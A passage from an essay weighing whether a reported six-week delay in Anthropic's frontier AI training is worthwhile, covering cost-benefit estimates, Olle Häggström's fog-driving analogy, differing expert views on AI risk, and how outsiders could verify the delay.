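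A small delay also needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and the six weeks hold back those benefits by the same two and a half days, the delay would lead to about 68,000 deaths. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 117,000. Anyone whose estimate is near Hubinger's 10% should think six weeks of better security could do that. For the median sceptic, the delay would have to remove about 0.7% of the danger he sees, which isn't absurd either. Diario TI reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, what people learn and fix during the delay matters more than how long it lasts.

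The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström thinks it is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he wants the driver to stop. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he thought 85 was closer.

His comparison also applies to how much to slow down, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 50 km/h needs about 31% of the distance it needs at 90, and at 85 it needs 89%. Slowing to 50 would save a driver who can see the edge a short way ahead, but a reduction to 85 would hardly help anyone. If the driver can't see past the windscreen, as in Häggström's version, no speed is safe. Christiano expects warnings from weaker systems before a disaster, which would be like driving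 in thinner fog, while Soares expects the change to come with little notice. Lifland's group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, so it wants to pause AI research while governments negotiate with China. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a more practical difficulty. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, and nobody outside will see training begin, so the public has only the company's word for the delay. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He reports that the shares rose on the morning of the announcement, which suggests investors did not see it as much of a sacrifice. An evaluator with an employee's access could confirm when training starts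 and what the staff did in the meantime, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.
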